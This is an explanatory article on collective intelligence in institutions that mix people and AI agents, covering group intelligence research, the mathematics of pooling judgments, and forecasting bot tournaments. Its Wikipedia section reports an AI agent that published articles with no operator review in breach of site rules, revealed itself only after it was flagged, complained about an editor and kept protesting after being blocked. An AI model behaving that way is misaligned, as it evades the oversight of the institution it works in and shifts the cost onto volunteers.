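# Collective intelligence in institutions that mix people and AI agents

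## What a mixed institution of people and AI agents is

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group, as distinct from its individual members, to solve problems, make judgments and reach decisions. Markets, courts, scientific journals and encyclopedias depend on it to combine pieces of what many people know into prices, verdicts, accepted findings and articles. For most of these institutions' history, people did nearly all of this work, with some help from narrow programs such as trading algorithms. AI agents that keep running, remember earlier work and act on someone's behalf now do part of it too. Researchers in economics, sociology, psychology and computer science study these mixed institutions. They mainly ask when people and agents together reach better results than either would alone, and who is responsible for bad results.

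### An agent edits Wikipedia

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write and police. It added articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting, including one on Long Bets, a forum for wagers about the distant future. According to the newsletter The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account belonged to an AI agent that ran on Anthropic's language model Claude and OpenClaw, open-source software for agents that work unattended. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) identified the agent's operator as a company's chief technology officer. An operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and can answer for it.

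In its blog post *The Interrogation*, the agent TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote that its operator set a general direction and that it picked the articles itself. It also wrote that the operator reviewed nothing before it went live and learned of the edits when Wikipedia's editors did. A saved edit on Wikipedia takes effect at once, so strangers were the first people to judge these articles. Volunteers who check every newly created page recognised the prose as machine-written and flagged it on 6 March. The agent then disclosed on its user page that it was an AI agent. An administrator blocked the account as an unapproved bot, and the site's rules also forbade anyone to generate a new article from scratch with a language model. Editors turned the Long Bets article into a redirect, a page that only sends the reader to another one. When the blocking administrator came back with questions, the agent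 named its supposed operator. It later posted a complaint about another editor's conduct, and an administrator took away its right to post even on its own discussion page. The agent continued to protest on a blog, which 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quoted at length.

The editors also tightened their rules before the month ended. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes a discussion among more than 40 editors that ended in overwhelming support for a guideline against machine-generated text in both new and existing articles. An agent's draft, a patroller's suspicion, an editor's redirect and rules that the episode helped to change therefore all shaped what readers later found under "Long Bets".

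It is uncertain who decided what, because the agent generated the account of the operator's role, and The Wikipedian noted that the blog post left out the conduct complaint. Some editors doubted that there was an agent and suspected a person playing one. One of them answered that it made no difference to how Wikipedia should proceed, which is a fair point about enforcement but a weaker one about responsibility. The site's procedures for discipline and appeal assume someone "who has standing, who persists across sessions", as TomWikiAssist put it. The name the editors had might have been false, and nobody could punish the source that gave it.

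### What groups can do that their members cannot

The most cited attempt to measure collective intelligence borrows its method from tests of individual intelligence. People who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a common source behind correlated scores, typically attributes 30 to 50 percent of the variance to a single factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups show the same pattern. In their first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgments and negotiations over limited resources, then played checkers against a computer. One factor, which they called *c*, accounted for 43 percent of the variance in the groups' scores, and the next factor for only 18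 percent. The correlation between a group's *c* and its checkers result was 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between members' average intelligence and checkers results was 0.18, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a sample of that size. A second study, with 152 groups of two to five, produced nearly the same results.

Groups tended to have a higher *c* when their members were good at reading emotion from pictures of eyes (correlation 0.26), and a lower *c* when a few people did most of the talking (correlation −0.41 with the unevenness of speaking turns).

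Researchers still dispute whether *c* is a real general ability. Credé and Howardson argued that the evidence did not establish it, and Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, pooled eight independent samples totaling 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between *c* and performance on other tasks, half of what the checkers game had suggested. Only some of the samples controlled for the members' own intelligence. A later review, *High-performing teams*, cites work that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logical puzzles, but several factors for planning, conflict and creative work. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and concluded that collective memory, attention and reasoning underlie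 the general factor.

The modest version of the claim still holds. What a group achieves depends partly on how its members exchange information, not only on how able each of them is. But these groups were small, and those in the original studies were assembled at random for one session. An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules that turns many people's actions into a collective result. It needs a form of aggregation, a rule or process that combines many judgments or actions into one, such as an average, a vote, a price or, on Wikipedia, continual revision. Two older bodies of work explain how aggregation can work among people who never meet, or who each see only part of the task.

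Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, started from the fact that the knowledge an economy needs never exists in one place. Much of it is knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of a half-empty steamer or a manager's of an idle machine. Hayek used tin to show how prices spread such knowledge. If a mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the few people who know bid for what remains and the price rises. Users of tin then economise, and makers of substitutes see more demand, as do their suppliers. Almost none of them know the cause or need to, because they can tell from the price that tin has become scarcer, which is all that matters to them. Hayek added that this local knowledge cannot enter statistics, so no central authority can collect it. A language model trained on published text also lacks much of this knowledge,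 though an agent with access to its operator's stock records and calendar may have some of it.

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied a much smaller system, the navigation team on a US Navy ship. Near land, about five people had to work out the ship's position every few minutes. They took sightings of known landmarks and drew the lines of sight on a chart, and the ship lay where the lines crossed. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) treated the team and its instruments as one computing system. Someone with a navigation tool has different abilities from the same person without it, and a group's cognitive properties depend on how it is organised in ways that a study of each member would miss. Hutchins also concluded from simulations in the book that more communication is not always better.

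### The agent as a member

A mixed institution is one in which both people and persistent agents hold roles that affect the result. A persistent agent is a software system, usually with a language model at its core, that keeps memory or identity over time and acts without a prompt for each step. Hutchins's charts and instruments contributed to the thinking but did not choose which landmark to look at, while a persistent agent does make choices of that kind.

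Wikipedia does not become a mixed institution when a person asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, reads the suggestion and saves it, because that person decides each step and the other editors still deal with one contributor. Wikipedia's new guideline makes roughly the same distinction. It lets editors use a language model to refine their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) observe in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that much of the existing research concerns such pairs of one human and one system. Institutions, by contrast, involve many people and many systems that affect one another indirectly. The boundary is not sharp, because if thousands of editors rely on the same model, their contributions may come to resemble one another even though a person controls every account.

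The opposite case is a population made up only of agents. An early example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents on which TomWikiAssist also posted. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) proposes studying such populations in their own right, as possible sources of both original ideas and harm. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that what they can do will depend on the institutions that govern them as well as on the models, and calls for experiments that compare different institutional arrangements. In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) place human-only and AI-only groups at the two ends of a range, with mixed groups in between. Far more is known about human-only and AI-only groups than about mixed ones, and they warn that a finding about one kind of task may not apply to another.

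They also use the term "hybrid intelligence", whose standard definition requires that people and AI do better together than either would alone. A mixed institution doesn't have to meet that requirement, and may well do worse than the all-human institution it replaced.

### Participants or a medium

Two papers that share an author disagree about what has joined these institutions. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, who all work with a research team at Google, reject the idea of a single artificial mind that improves itself until it surpasses everyone. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let knowledge accumulate across generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy coordinated people over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian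 scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, and in that sense the system he served was cleverer than he was. They expect the next leap to come the same way, from billions of people and even more agents in shifting combinations they call "centaurs". A centaur can be one person directing many agents, one agent serving many people, or many of each. They want as much effort to go into institutions for agents, which they call institutional alignment, as into the agents themselves. In such institutions, an agent's identity would matter less than whether it can fill a role, much as a court needs a judge but not a particular one.

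Their case rests mainly on historical analogy. The experiments they cite examine what happens inside a single model. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different perspectives as they work through a problem, and strengthening that debate made the answers more accurate. This is suggestive evidence about reasoning, but it is little evidence about a market or a ministry with agents in it.

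A year earlier, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are not agents and that treating them as agents misleads people. They group models with print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what others have learned. They cite Hayek's account of prices, in which a price compresses a great deal of detail into one usable number and loses most of that detail. A model does something comparable to a vast body of text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. Models then raise the same questions as older technologies of this kind, such as whether they make a culture more uniform and who captures the gains.

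James Evans co-wrote both papers. Both set aside the idea of a lone superintelligence, place AI in the same history as writing and bureaucracy, and predict that societies will need new checks comparable to peer review or securities regulation. They disagree about whether AI is a medium through which people deal with one another or a participant in its own right. Farrell and colleagues accepted that future systems might be agents, but thought existing ones were very far from it and compared language models to library card catalogues.

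As a description, the earlier view fits a bare language model better than one that somebody has given memory, tools and a standing assignment, such as TomWikiAssist. TomWikiAssist recombined other people's writing, as the 2025 paper would lead one to expect. But it also chose a subject, published an article and lodged a complaint about the conduct of an editor who challenged it, which a card catalogue does not do. Yasseri and colleagues distinguish a machine's observable behaviour from the intentions that people read into it. The study of institutions does not require deciding whether an agent has intentions. The behaviour is enough, because the agent took steps that no person chose and those steps affected the result.

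### How agents differ from human members

An operator can copy an agent. Evans and colleagues describe agents that split into several versions, give each a part of the task and then recombine the results. An operator could also give each copy its own account, which is a problem wherever an institution counts individual members. An operator can also reset an agent to an earlier state, or replace its underlying model without changing the account name. Institutions rely heavily on memory and reputation, but an agent that has been reset may not remember last month's warning, and one whose model has been replaced may not behave as its record suggests.

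Agents are fast and do not tire. An agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed Wikipedia's new guideline, told Adair. Speed is a poor way to detect them, though, because an agent can also slow down. The Wikipedian reported that TomWikiAssist kept to a human pace and volume, which the site's rules on bot-like editing did not anticipate. (The agent's own post describes its editing as "at scale", so the two accounts do not quite match.)

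Agents with different operators may run on the same model, and so may make the same mistake for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be, and weaker than agreement between two human editors with different educations and blind spots.

Finally, an agent has no stakes of its own. A human editor who is blocked can lose standing built up over years, but no one has identified anything that TomWikiAssist lost when it was blocked. Any embarrassment fell on its operator, whom the editors could not reliably name. Fines, dismissal and loss of reputation influence an agent only through its operator, and only if the institution can find that operator.

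### How a mixture changes behaviour

Those traits alone would make a mixed institution's results differ from a human one's, but there are other reasons. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on trading algorithms, social media bots, Wikipedia's older bots and similar systems, and distinguishes three ways the presence of machines changes a collective outcome.

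Machines behave differently from people, and this can affect a group even when its members don't know that machines are present. In the research that the review covers, machines tended to be more predictable, more precise and harder to influence. Hidden bots that always cooperate can increase cooperation in a group, because people imitate and repay cooperative neighbours, although in some experiments the bots did not have this effect. Agents built on language models may not be harder to influence than people. Scripted bots cannot respond to arguments, but TomWikiAssist changed its user page within hours of being challenged.

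People also cooperate less with machines than with one another, demand more from them and judge their mistakes more harshly. Yasseri and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which participants played repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate. The experimenters either told participants truthfully which kind of partner they had or misled them. People cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but this difference disappeared when they knew they were playing with a bot. Requiring agents to disclose that they are machines can therefore reduce cooperation, though an institution may still decide that disclosure is worth it.

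The third change is in how people treat each other, and the suspicion that machines might be present is enough to cause it. Wikipedia's editors now have to ask whether a person is behind any fluent new account, and some of those newcomers will be people. The effect can also be benign. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which human traders behaved more rationally because algorithms were in the market, which led to smaller price bubbles. Testing the agent on its own would not reveal these changes.

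### Better than whom?

A claim that AI "improves" a group's work can mean two things. Augmentation means that people with AI do better than people alone. Synergy means that people with AI do better than the better of people alone and AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, illustrate the gap with an experiment that used the same design, and an AI of the same accuracy, on different tasks:

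| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Gain over people | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |

Both tasks showed augmentation, more so with the hotel reviews, but only the bird task showed synergy. In the review task, people turned some of the AI's correct answers into wrong ones, so anyone who cared only about accuracy should have used the AI alone. The researchers hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

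The hotel reviews are closer to the average case. An update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. It expresses each effect as *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, a medium-sized gain, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on far fewer comparisons (171, against 1,955 for the first) because most experimenters did not test the AI alone. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both measures, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that they cannot show that dividing the work was the cause.

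These results come from experiments on tasks, and the researchers do not extend them to the long-run performance of organisations. Synergy is also hard to test on an institution, since that would take three versions of it, one with only people, one with only agents and one with both. In some institutions, agents alone are not a real option because the law or ordinary ethics requires a person to decide, so augmentation is the comparison that matters there.

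### Five stages of handling information

An institution's work has five stages, and an average gain or loss does not show at which stage it arose. In gathering, members notice or look up information that others do not have. In sharing, that information reaches others, either in full or in a compressed form such as the price of tin. In weighing, the institution settles how much each contribution counts. This determines each participant's influence, which is how much the collective result would change if that participant's input changed. In deciding, the institution commits to a result, such as a sale, a ruling or an article that stands. In correcting, someone finds an error and has the means to repair it.

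In real institutions, the stages overlap or change order. A market weighs information and shares it at the same time, through the price, while Wikipedia's editors publish first and weigh afterwards. An agent can also help at one stage and do harm at another. TomWikiAssist gathered sources and shared a draft that The Wikipedian called a competent summary, with hardly any effort from its operator. Unpaid volunteers had to do the weighing and correcting, which meant reading the articles, working out what had written them and finding someone to hold responsible.

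## Pooling separate judgments from people and AI

An institution can have its members answer a question separately, without talking to each other, and then combine their answers with a fixed rule such as a majority vote, an average or a median. Forecasting websites combine probabilities this way, and researchers have tried it with medical diagnoses and investment choices. Prediction markets also pool judgments, but their traders watch one another's prices. Because the members don't influence one another when they answer separately, fairly simple mathematics can predict when the group will do better than its members and when it is worth adding AI to a group of people.

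### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how far to trust the majority of a jury. Suppose an odd number of jurors choose between two answers, one of them correct. Each juror has the same probability *p* of choosing correctly, and their errors are independent, meaning that one juror's error doesn't make another's more or less likely. Condorcet proved that if *p* is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If *p* is below one half, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the jury grows.

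If each juror is right 60 percent of the time, a jury of 3 is right 65 percent of the time, a jury of 11 is right 75 percent of the time, and a jury of 101 is right about 98 percent of the time. If each juror is right only 40 percent of the time, the jury of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

Most of the benefit of pooling disappears when the judgments are not independent. If all 101 jurors ask the same chatbot and repeat its answer, the jury is exactly as accurate as the chatbot. The same is true if only 51 of them do this, because their votes decide every verdict regardless of what the other 50 know. Keeping jurors in separate rooms does not guarantee independence. People who heard the same misleading witness can make the same mistake, and so can models trained on the same misleading text.

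### What averaging does to error

Many institutions need a number and not a verdict: a probability, a budget estimate, a sales forecast. For averages there is an identity that holds for any set of answers to any question, with no assumption about independence:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − spread of the members

The spread is the average squared distance between each member's answer and the group's average. Suppose three people guess that a 100-kilogram crate weighs 94, 103 and 115 kilograms. Their average guess is 104, which has a squared error of 16. Their individual squared errors are 36, 9 and 225, which average 90. Their guesses are 10, 1 and 11 kilograms away from 104, so the spread is 74. Subtracting the spread from the average individual squared error gives 16, the squared error of the group's average.

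So the average can never have a larger squared error than the members have on average, and the difference between the two equals the spread of the members' guesses. The best member can still be more accurate than the average, as the person who guessed 103 is here, but usually nobody knows beforehand who that will be. A wider spread also doesn't make the average more accurate by itself. A fourth person who guessed 300 would greatly increase the spread, but would increase the members' average squared error even more and move the group's answer from 104 to 153.

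The identity describes a single question after the fact. Someone who is putting together a panel needs to know how its members' errors behave over many questions, and for that the useful quantity is error correlation: how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose that *n* judges are equally accurate, that none of them leans high or low overall, and that every pair has the same error correlation *r*. If one judge's typical squared error is *v*, the average of all of them has a typical squared error of *v* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. An average of *m* fully independent judges would have *v* / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

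*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Three language models with an error correlation of 0.77 count as 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2 independent judges. A hundred people with a correlation of 0.2 count as 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. As a group grows, its effective number of independent judges approaches 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation. Adding another 9,900 people with the same correlation would raise 4.8 only to 5.0, and any number of models with a correlation of 0.77 would count as no more than 1.3.

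The formula leaves out any error that all the judges share on average. If everyone overestimates by ten, the group does too, however large it is.

### Adding models to a human crowd

For simplicity, we assume that each model is as accurate as each person. If the models' errors are independent of the people's, the effective numbers add up, and the mixed crowd is equivalent to 4.8 + 1.2 = 6.0 independent judges. This requires giving about 20 percent of the weight to the three models together and 80 percent to the hundred people. If an institution instead weights every judge equally, the models get 3 votes in 103, and the crowd is equivalent to only 5.1 independent judges.

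Suppose instead that a model's errors correlate with a person's at 0.2, just as one person's do with another's. Then adding the models achieves almost nothing, and the effective number stays at 4.8 even with the best possible weights. A correlation as low as 0.2 is enough to cause this because averaging over a hundred people has already removed nearly all the error peculiar to any one of them. The remaining error is almost entirely shared, and adding models that also have it can't correct it.

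AI helps a human crowd under two conditions. Its errors must be only weakly correlated with the error that remains after averaging the crowd's judgments, and the weights given to the AI and the crowd must reflect how accurate each is. The first condition is harder to meet when the crowd is larger.

### How alike the models' errors are

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured error correlation on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events and earn scores for accuracy. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability from the question and its background text. The models came from three competing companies, yet their pairwise error correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, a mean of 0.77. Spiro equates the three models with about 1.3 independent judges, but that figure is the formula's limit for any number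 of models. All three also overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, a shared bias that averaging cannot remove.

These models are now old, and the exact levels are out of date. The comparison with people is also imperfect. Spiro's figure for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier research and not from the same 568 questions. Spiro also measures error as the gap between a probability and the outcome, scored as 1 or 0. If two faultless forecasters both gave 30 percent to events that happen 30 percent of the time, both would be off by 0.7 whenever such an event happened and by 0.3 whenever it didn't. Their errors would correlate perfectly although neither had made a mistake. Part of the 0.77 probably arises this way, and human forecasters scored in the same way would show the same effect. The 1.2 and 4.8 are therefore better as illustrations of the formula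 than as a comparison of AI and human judges.

Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The Metaculus crowd did tend to move towards the probabilities that the models later gave (correlation 0.20). But it also moved towards the truth, as crowds do when news comes in, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models' probabilities was indistinguishable from zero. The test could easily have missed a real effect. It had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it compared the last forecast before November 2022 with the first one after January 2023, so it covered only the first couple of months in which forecasters had ChatGPT.

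Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters already erred in much the same subject areas as the models later did. The correlation between the two patterns was 0.87, but it covers only five subject areas, so the evidence is very weak. If models learn some of their errors from human writing, their errors are related to those of a human crowd, and the total of 6.0 judges above is a best case.

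Some models are more alike than others, and researchers at the forecasting company Mantic tried to use this when combining forecasts. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) asked which forecasts to combine when limited to five per question. They chose from five models, each with the same news-gathering software, and used 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The best combination used two forecasts from an open model they had trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it. On a scale where a constant forecast of 50 percent earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100, removing Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points and removing the specially trained model lowered it by about 0.6. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini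 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could stand in for the other.

Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of the five on its own, but it contributed most because its forecasts were unlike the rest. The researchers picked the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it, and they calculated no margins of error. The amounts are therefore rough, and the researchers rely only on the ranking. Bot builders seem to have reached a similar view. The best-placed open-source bot in a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 included Grok because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others'.

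In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) used a statistical procedure to choose the weights for combining the probabilities of 15 models. The procedure learned the weights from 160 older questions, and Douven tested them on 94 questions that were settled after the models' training data ended. He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, for which lower is better and a constant forecast of 50 percent earns 0.25. A plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313, worse than the constant forecast, while the weighted combination scored 0.241, slightly better than it. The models could not look anything up, which put them at a great disadvantage. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (0.48), but hardly at all with how accurate it was. Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so the combined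 probability fell when theirs rose.

Accuracy still matters. The models in Aitchison and colleagues' pool were within a few points of one another in accuracy, so the main difference between them was how much their forecasts diverged. In a pool with large differences in skill, weak members make the combined forecast noticeably worse, as the Metaculus tournaments show.

### People against bots

Since 2024 Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots, programs that combine language models with news searches and answer without human help. It compares the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, Metaculus chose the bots for the team by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, and it hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. For yes-or-no questions, it took the median of each team's probabilities. Neither team discussed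 the questions as a group, so the round compared two pools of separate judgments.

The bots have nearly caught up with the professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.935). Their lead was 1.25 points in the spring and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still do somewhat better than individual bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

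The same tournaments show how large a pool of bots should be. In the spring, the best bot alone finished 4.51 points behind the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots finished about 2 points behind. Beyond ten, each added bot tended to make the team worse. Wilson found the same pattern in the summer, when a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. Under the jury theorem, a larger group is sure to do better only if the new members are about as good as the existing ones. Taking the median limits the effect of a few wild answers, but it can't correct for a majority of poor ones.

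The Metaculus Cup, a contest open to both people and programs, gives a similar picture of their relative skill. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer edition on 20 August. AI systems had taken the top two places when it ended in September, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) noted that no AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people.

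An entrant's rank in the Cup depends on how many questions it answers as well as on skill, which favours programs. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives an example from the summer of 2025, when one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 entrants. It also came 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so about 500 of the entrants it beat had answered fewer.

A third comparison is more contested. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that leading models had caught up with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024 and that the institute had to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but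 its objection is sound. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus team contests, in which the professionals answered the same questions as the bots during the same months. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further than the institute and writes that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The claim that the best bots equal the best people is well supported, but the evidence that they beat them comes more from the Cup than from the contests with professional teams, which have not yet lost to the bots.

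Pooling is best suited to judges of equal skill, so the obvious next step is to average the professionals' judgments with the bots'. The spring analysis scored the teams only against each other, though it contains a hint that they would complement each other. The professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but the total scores were almost level because many of the bots' wins were larger. The bots also did better on the numerical questions and worse on the multiple-choice ones, though there were only 21 numerical and 9 multiple-choice questions. If the two teams go wrong on different questions, each can correct the other, but how much they would gain depends on the correlation between their errors, which these results do not include.

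### Tests of synergy

The 2024 meta-analysis of synergy by Vaccaro and colleagues, now mostly of historical interest, covered 106 experiments and found that combinations of people and AI fell short of the better partner by 0.23, compared with 0.35 in the 2026 update. The combinations did better than either partner alone when people were the stronger partner, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In most of these earlier experiments, though, a person saw the AI's answer before deciding and had to judge, case by case, when to trust it. Pooling replaces that judgment with a rule.

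*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of pooling. It used 2,133 written case descriptions with known diagnoses. Physicians had supplied 40,762 diagnoses for these cases, each a ranked list of possibilities, and the researchers obtained similar lists from five language models. They translated the free-text answers into a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for a disease counted as one answer, and then combined the lists by rank. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. This was synergy with AI as the stronger side, since the pooled models alone beat most individual physicians.

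Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different kinds of error. When the models missed a diagnosis, physicians often had it. Open-ended diagnosis also suits pooling unusually well because there is one right answer and an enormous number of wrong ones. Independent mistakes therefore rarely coincide, and even a few matching answers are good evidence. Pooling lacks this advantage on yes-or-no questions, where everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, and the cases were texts with the relevant facts already selected, so the study is strong evidence about the method but weaker evidence about clinics today.

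Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, found the opposite result with business ventures. They used 30 American technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, so nobody could know the outcome. Language models compared every pair of projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons, and predicted which project in each pair would raise more. A crowd of 346 managers made the same kind of comparison, and three investors with business degrees ranked all the projects under supervision. The study measured accuracy as the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

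| Judge | Correlation with the actual ranking |
|---|---|
| Crowd of managers | 0.19 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Average of 19 models | 0.51 |
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 |
| Best model and best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Best model and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |

The 0.51 is the mean of the models' separate results, not the result of a pooled ranking. Adding the best investor's judgments to the best model's made the result worse. Adding a second strong model appeared to help slightly, but a difference of 0.03 across 30 projects is weak evidence.

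Csaszar and colleagues used standard rules that treat both rankings alike, but a rough calculation suggests that even with the best weights, adding the investor's ranking would barely have improved on the model's alone. Correlations of 0.74, 0.45 and 0.67 imply that the two rankings correlated with each other at about 0.58. The ideal weight for the investor was then about 5 percent, which would have improved on the model's result by less than 0.001, because the model's ranking already reflected nearly everything the investor had noticed.

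The study is weaker evidence against pooling than it looks, because the researchers identified the best model only after seeing the results. Someone choosing beforehand might well have picked a different model, and the average model did far worse than the best. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 new projects, the models' ranking correlated only moderately with the first ranking, at 0.54. Pooling partly protects against relying on the wrong judge, and a comparison with the best model leaves out that benefit.

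### When AI is the stronger judge

If neither of two judges has a systematic lean, adding the weaker judge's estimate with the right weight can improve on the stronger judge alone only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the stronger judge's typical error divided by the weaker judge's. If people's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, for example, the correlation must be below 0.5. The invented figures below illustrate this, with the AI's typical error fixed at 10.

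| People's typical error | Error correlation | Best weight for people | Error with the best weight | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 50% | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 15 | 0.3 | 23% | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 11% | 9.8 | 12.4 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0% | 10.0 | 13.6 |

When people and the AI are equally accurate, pooling their judgments with equal weights reduces the error by almost a fifth. As the AI becomes more accurate than people, the possible gain from pooling shrinks to 2 percent, and equal weights do more harm. An institution that keeps giving people half the weight out of habit will soon do worse than the AI alone. The right weight is also hard to find, because distinguishing a weight of 11 percent from zero takes a long record of past cases, and that record goes out of date whenever someone replaces the model.

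Synergy doesn't disappear at any fixed level of AI skill, but as AI improves, it depends more on how much people's errors differ from the AI's. Csaszar and colleagues gave people and models the same information about each project, which made the comparison fair but removed one of the best reasons to ask people. An investor who had met the founders, or a manager who knew that a supplier was in trouble, would have had information that no model could get from the project's description. Such information is what Hayek called knowledge of time and place, and it is valuable in a pool whether or not the person who has it is the better judge in general.

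The result also depends on which errors matter. The crowd of managers ranked the 30 projects badly, but its five favourites raised 85 percent as much money as the five most successful projects, compared with 50 percent for the best investor's five favourites. The sums ranged from $10 to more than $480,000, so this measure depended heavily on a few very large projects, and luck may have played a part. Still, someone who wanted to fund winners would have had reason to consult the crowd, even though its overall ranking was nearly useless.

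Using a single weight for every question is crude. If the diagnoses that physicians catch and the models miss fall mainly in certain kinds of case, a weight of 11 percent everywhere is too small in those cases and unhelpful in the others. It would be better to give physicians most of the weight in those cases and little in the rest, provided someone can recognise the cases beforehand.

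## Searching for solutions in connected groups

Many problems require a group to find possible answers before it can vote on them, as when a laboratory looks for a better battery material. The laboratory's members usually watch one another's results as they work, so a good idea can spread and nobody has to repeat a search that a colleague has finished. But this also means that the members are no longer independent, so the mathematics of combining independent judgments doesn't apply to them. They face a trade-off between exploration, which is searching for new solutions, and exploitation, which is refining the best one found so far. A group has to explore enough to get past its first decent idea, but it benefits from what it finds only if it also spends time on exploitation.

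### Easy problems and hard ones

Researchers often picture a problem as a landscape in which each place is a possible solution and its height represents how good that solution is. An easy problem has a single hill, so anyone who keeps walking uphill reaches the top. A hard problem has many hills of different heights, and someone who only walks uphill gets stuck on the nearest one.

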